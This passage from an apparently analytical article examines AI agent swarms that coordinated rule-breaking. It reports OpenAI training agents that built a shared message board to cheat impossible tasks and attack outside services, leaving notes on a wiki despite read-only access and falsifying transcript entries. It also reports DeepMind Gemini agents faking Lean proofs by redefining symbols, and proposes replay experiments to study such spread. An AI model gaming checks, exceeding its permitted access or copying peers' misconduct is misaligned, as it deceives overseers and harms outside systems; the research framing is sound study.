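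Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. We can't assume the same rate for all the agents, because those that found the board were mostly already searching for a way to cheat, and the figure excludes the tens of thousands that never found it.

### Separate inventions and copies

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help with a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of them had found PHASEONE10841's messages and copied the method, but PHASEONE10841 concluded in its written reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

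An investigator can avoid this mistake by checking when each agent first did something and when it first read about another agent doing it. The behaviour counts as a separate invention only if the agent did it before reading about it. METR was able to apply this kind of test to personal mailboxes, folders where others could leave messages for a particular agent. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent described a mailbox in its reasoning as a new convention it might introduce, so the investigators believe this was a second invention. The earliest clear copy they found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to make one too.

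Agents can also reach the same idea separately by reading the same source. Many of them believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and METR traces this belief to the published paper about ExploitGym. The claim also appeared on the board, so some agents may have learned it there. Much of the group's work went into dealing with this check, but OpenAI was not running one. Agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out by a forbidden method.

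Even these records have gaps. After looking for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages, the investigators concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of many transcripts were missing. They also had to reconstruct the times of actions, so the order of two events a few minutes apart is uncertain, and that order can determine whether an agent invented something or copied it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

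The text was far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR warns that this may have made the group of agents look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### The same behaviour before July

The July board followed an earlier one. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the same software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and a message board grew out of them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another case, from mid-June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

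On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software service, which erased the old messages. Agents made a new board within two days. They could not have learned to do this from the old messages, but they might have learned it through training, which changes a model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI says the research model had been trained while the unintended board existed. If reading the board helped agents to earn rewards, training may have made every later copy of the model more inclined to look for other agents.

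But agents could also have reinvented the board because they had the same impossible tasks and a similar shared service. Someone with access to the saved versions of the model could test this by running a version from before 12 May and a later one in the same setting, with no board to find. If only the later version regularly left notes, training would be the likely cause. The METR investigation did not cover the behaviour's origin in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

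OpenAI also deliberately trained some models to cooperate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

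Brown's account is plausible, and a researcher told the METR team that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. It also fits a remark by the AI company Anthropic that agents can use one another as tools but still struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers, which suggests that capable models don't automatically cooperate in this way. However, Brown was talking about OpenAI's models in general, and OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the METR report, so outsiders can't tell how much training in collaboration the July agents had received. Brown also attributes the change mainly to models becoming more general and powerful.

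If he is right about the training, the agents' willingness to help each other was partly a disposition of each agent. A tester could measure it by repeatedly showing a single agent a request for help and counting how often it agrees. Training to cooperate would not explain why the agents cooperated on an attack, but that also depends on how each agent responds when others are already breaking the rules.

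### A rare behaviour in a large group

Tests of single agents can easily miss a disposition that matters in a large group. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent in 200 breaks a certain rule without any prompting. The probability that 100 separate tests all miss this is

$$0.995^{100}=0.61.$$

The developer sees no violations in 100 tests and runs 1,200 agents. The probability that at least one of them breaks the rule is

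$$1-0.995^{1200}=0.998.$$

Suppose one in 200 agents breaks a rule when tested alone. In a group of 1,200 agents that cannot communicate, about six will break it. If the agents instead share a message board, the first rule-breaker may describe its method there. If every agent reads the description and half follow it, about 600 will break the rule. That rate is far higher than in the tests, but it still follows from how often a single agent breaks the rule unprompted and how often it copies a method it has read.

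Without a message from another agent, a tester needs 598 single-agent tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one violation. If the tester instead shows ten separate agents a message like the one on the board, the chance that at least one follows it is 99.9%. The 100 tests missed the problem partly because there were too few and partly because none included a message from another agent.

The rate of one in 200 would also depend on the situation. An agent given a solvable task has less reason to look for a way to cheat, so thousands of tests with solvable tasks might reveal nothing about agents given impossible ones. Short tests could also mislead, since some of the July agents ran for several days.

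### Replaying an agent with and without its messages

In the invented example, we know that the message caused most of the violations. With a real swarm, investigators can check for such a cause by replaying agents. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conversable Complexity* that experimenters can read and edit the memory files and tool outputs of language-model agents, so they can use "ablation replays" to test how these texts affect the group.

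To replay an agent, investigators restore its prompt as it stood just before a message arrived. They then let it continue many times with the message and many times without it. If $h$ is the agent's history, $m$ the message and $a$ the action of interest, the effect of the message is

$$P(a\mid h,m)-P(a\mid h).$$

If the agent joins an attack in 60 of 100 replays with the message and 3 of 100 without it, the effect is 57 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. Investigators should start the replays at the first relevant message, because the agent's later notes may repeat what it learned from that message. A third set of replays with an irrelevant message would show whether any interruption has the same effect.

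Such a replay measures the effect on one agent while the rest of the record stays fixed. It doesn't show what the group would have done without the message. If PHASEONE10841 had never posted, for example, the July agents would probably still have found a way to communicate, since a smaller board had already been active elsewhere for about five hours. Finding out what the group would have done requires rerunning the whole swarm, preferably many times.

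METR could not replay the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Anyone who replays these agents will need simulated versions of the outside services, so that the agents can't attack the real ones again.

The agents' written reasoning is weaker evidence. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This suggests that the other agents' behaviour influenced it. But it gave two reasons, and only a replay could show whether it would have continued just because the task seemed impossible.

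Without new experiments, it is also hard to say how much the group added. METR believes the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Some of the agents' experiments needed one agent to risk its own task while others watched the result. But by 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

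### DeepMind's 100 mathematicians

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which the agents had permission to communicate from the start. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each agent had its own workspace and a mathematical persona, and could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library.

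The agents had instructions to collaborate and not to cheat. Each problem belonged permanently to the first agent whose proof was accepted, so the number of available problems kept shrinking.

After 57 minutes the group had solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true, and the checking program accepted the result. Others found its false proofs in the library and learned the method from them. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four types:

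| Type | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Refused or hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed the flaw |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 (37%) cheated. All 38 ran the same model with the same rule against cheating, but they differed in their personas, what they had seen and their random draws. A tester should therefore measure how often the model cheats in a given situation. The 37% figure is only a rough guide to that rate, because the agents influenced one another.

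The five converts are the best evidence of that influence. After seeing other agents cheat without consequences, one reasoned that the threat of rejection "now appears to be a bluff." Clark describes others that gave up on honest proofs because cheating agents kept claiming the problems first.

Opposition spread through the same channels. One agent inspected the library, worked out what had happened and told three others privately. Another posted a public warning and filed a bug report. The Indian Express also mentions boycotts and proposals to repair the checking program. None of this stopped the cheating, since nobody read the complaints during the run and the agents could not remove a false proof.

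The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so it was not a single accident. Neither it nor the other two accounts mentions a control run in which agents could not communicate, which would show how many agents find the flaw by themselves. Another useful control would keep the library but let several agents receive credit for the same problem. If fewer agents converted, competition would be part of the explanation.

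Without these controls, we should be careful about The Next Web's conclusion that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating, only removed the audit. The first agent found the flaw by itself, so some cheating would probably have happened anyway. But other agents learned the method from the library, and agents that couldn't communicate might have cheated much less often.

### A hive mind or shared notes

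People have interpreted the July incident in very different ways. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees, which "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, calls the agents a tribe. He points to their shared rules, sacrifices for the group and the digital signatures they introduced after cases of impersonation, and says the agents were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community".

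The agents called their group a "collective" or a "swarm" and other agents "peers", and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." But an agent can respond to a description of its group without the group having a mind, because the description is part of its prompt.

On the other reading, these were many similar agents with similar problems, sharing notes. This explains much of what looks like a hive mind. Copies of one model are likely to understand one another's abbreviations, which METR suggests is one reason agents immediately grasped messages that seemed to lack context. Even the sacrifices often followed from an agent's own prospects. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and one agent that agreed to end its run early had concluded that its chances were "maybe already near zero". Another agent cancelled a risky experiment minutes before finishing because it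 might have spoiled the agent's own result.

The group was not well unified either. Agents ignored one another's requests to wait, overwrote shared work and accidentally posted under other agents' names. Some acted as managers. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

Many agents did work that could not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. "Sharing notes" is therefore too weak a description if it suggests that each agent was only looking after itself. A trained disposition to cooperate could explain this behaviour without a group mind.

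If "hive mind" means only that the agents shared aims and divided the work, both readings can be true. To decide between more definite versions, investigators could run the following tests:

- **Replace the group with a recording.** A single agent reads a copy of the board while a program posts the old messages on schedule. If it joins as often as the original agents did, the messages are enough and no live group is necessary. If it joins less often, replies to its own messages may matter, and a further test could supply those.
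- **Change who wrote the notes.** One set of agents learns that the notes come from copies of themselves, and another set reads the same notes under the name of an unrelated program. If the first set helps much more, loyalty to peers has an effect beyond the information in the notes. That would support Morris's reading, although the loyalty would still be a disposition of individual agents.
- **Simulate the group from single-agent responses.** If the simulation reproduces how many agents joined and how quickly, shared notes are a sufficient explanation. If it fails, the first thing to look for is a missing input, since some July agents also communicated outside the main board.
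- **Replace the members but keep the board.** If new agents continue the old projects, the written record can preserve the group's aims without the original members.

Something like the last test happened by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven identified in the analysis as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but so many agents had stopped that nobody can tell how much losing the coordinators mattered. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages using the method they found there.
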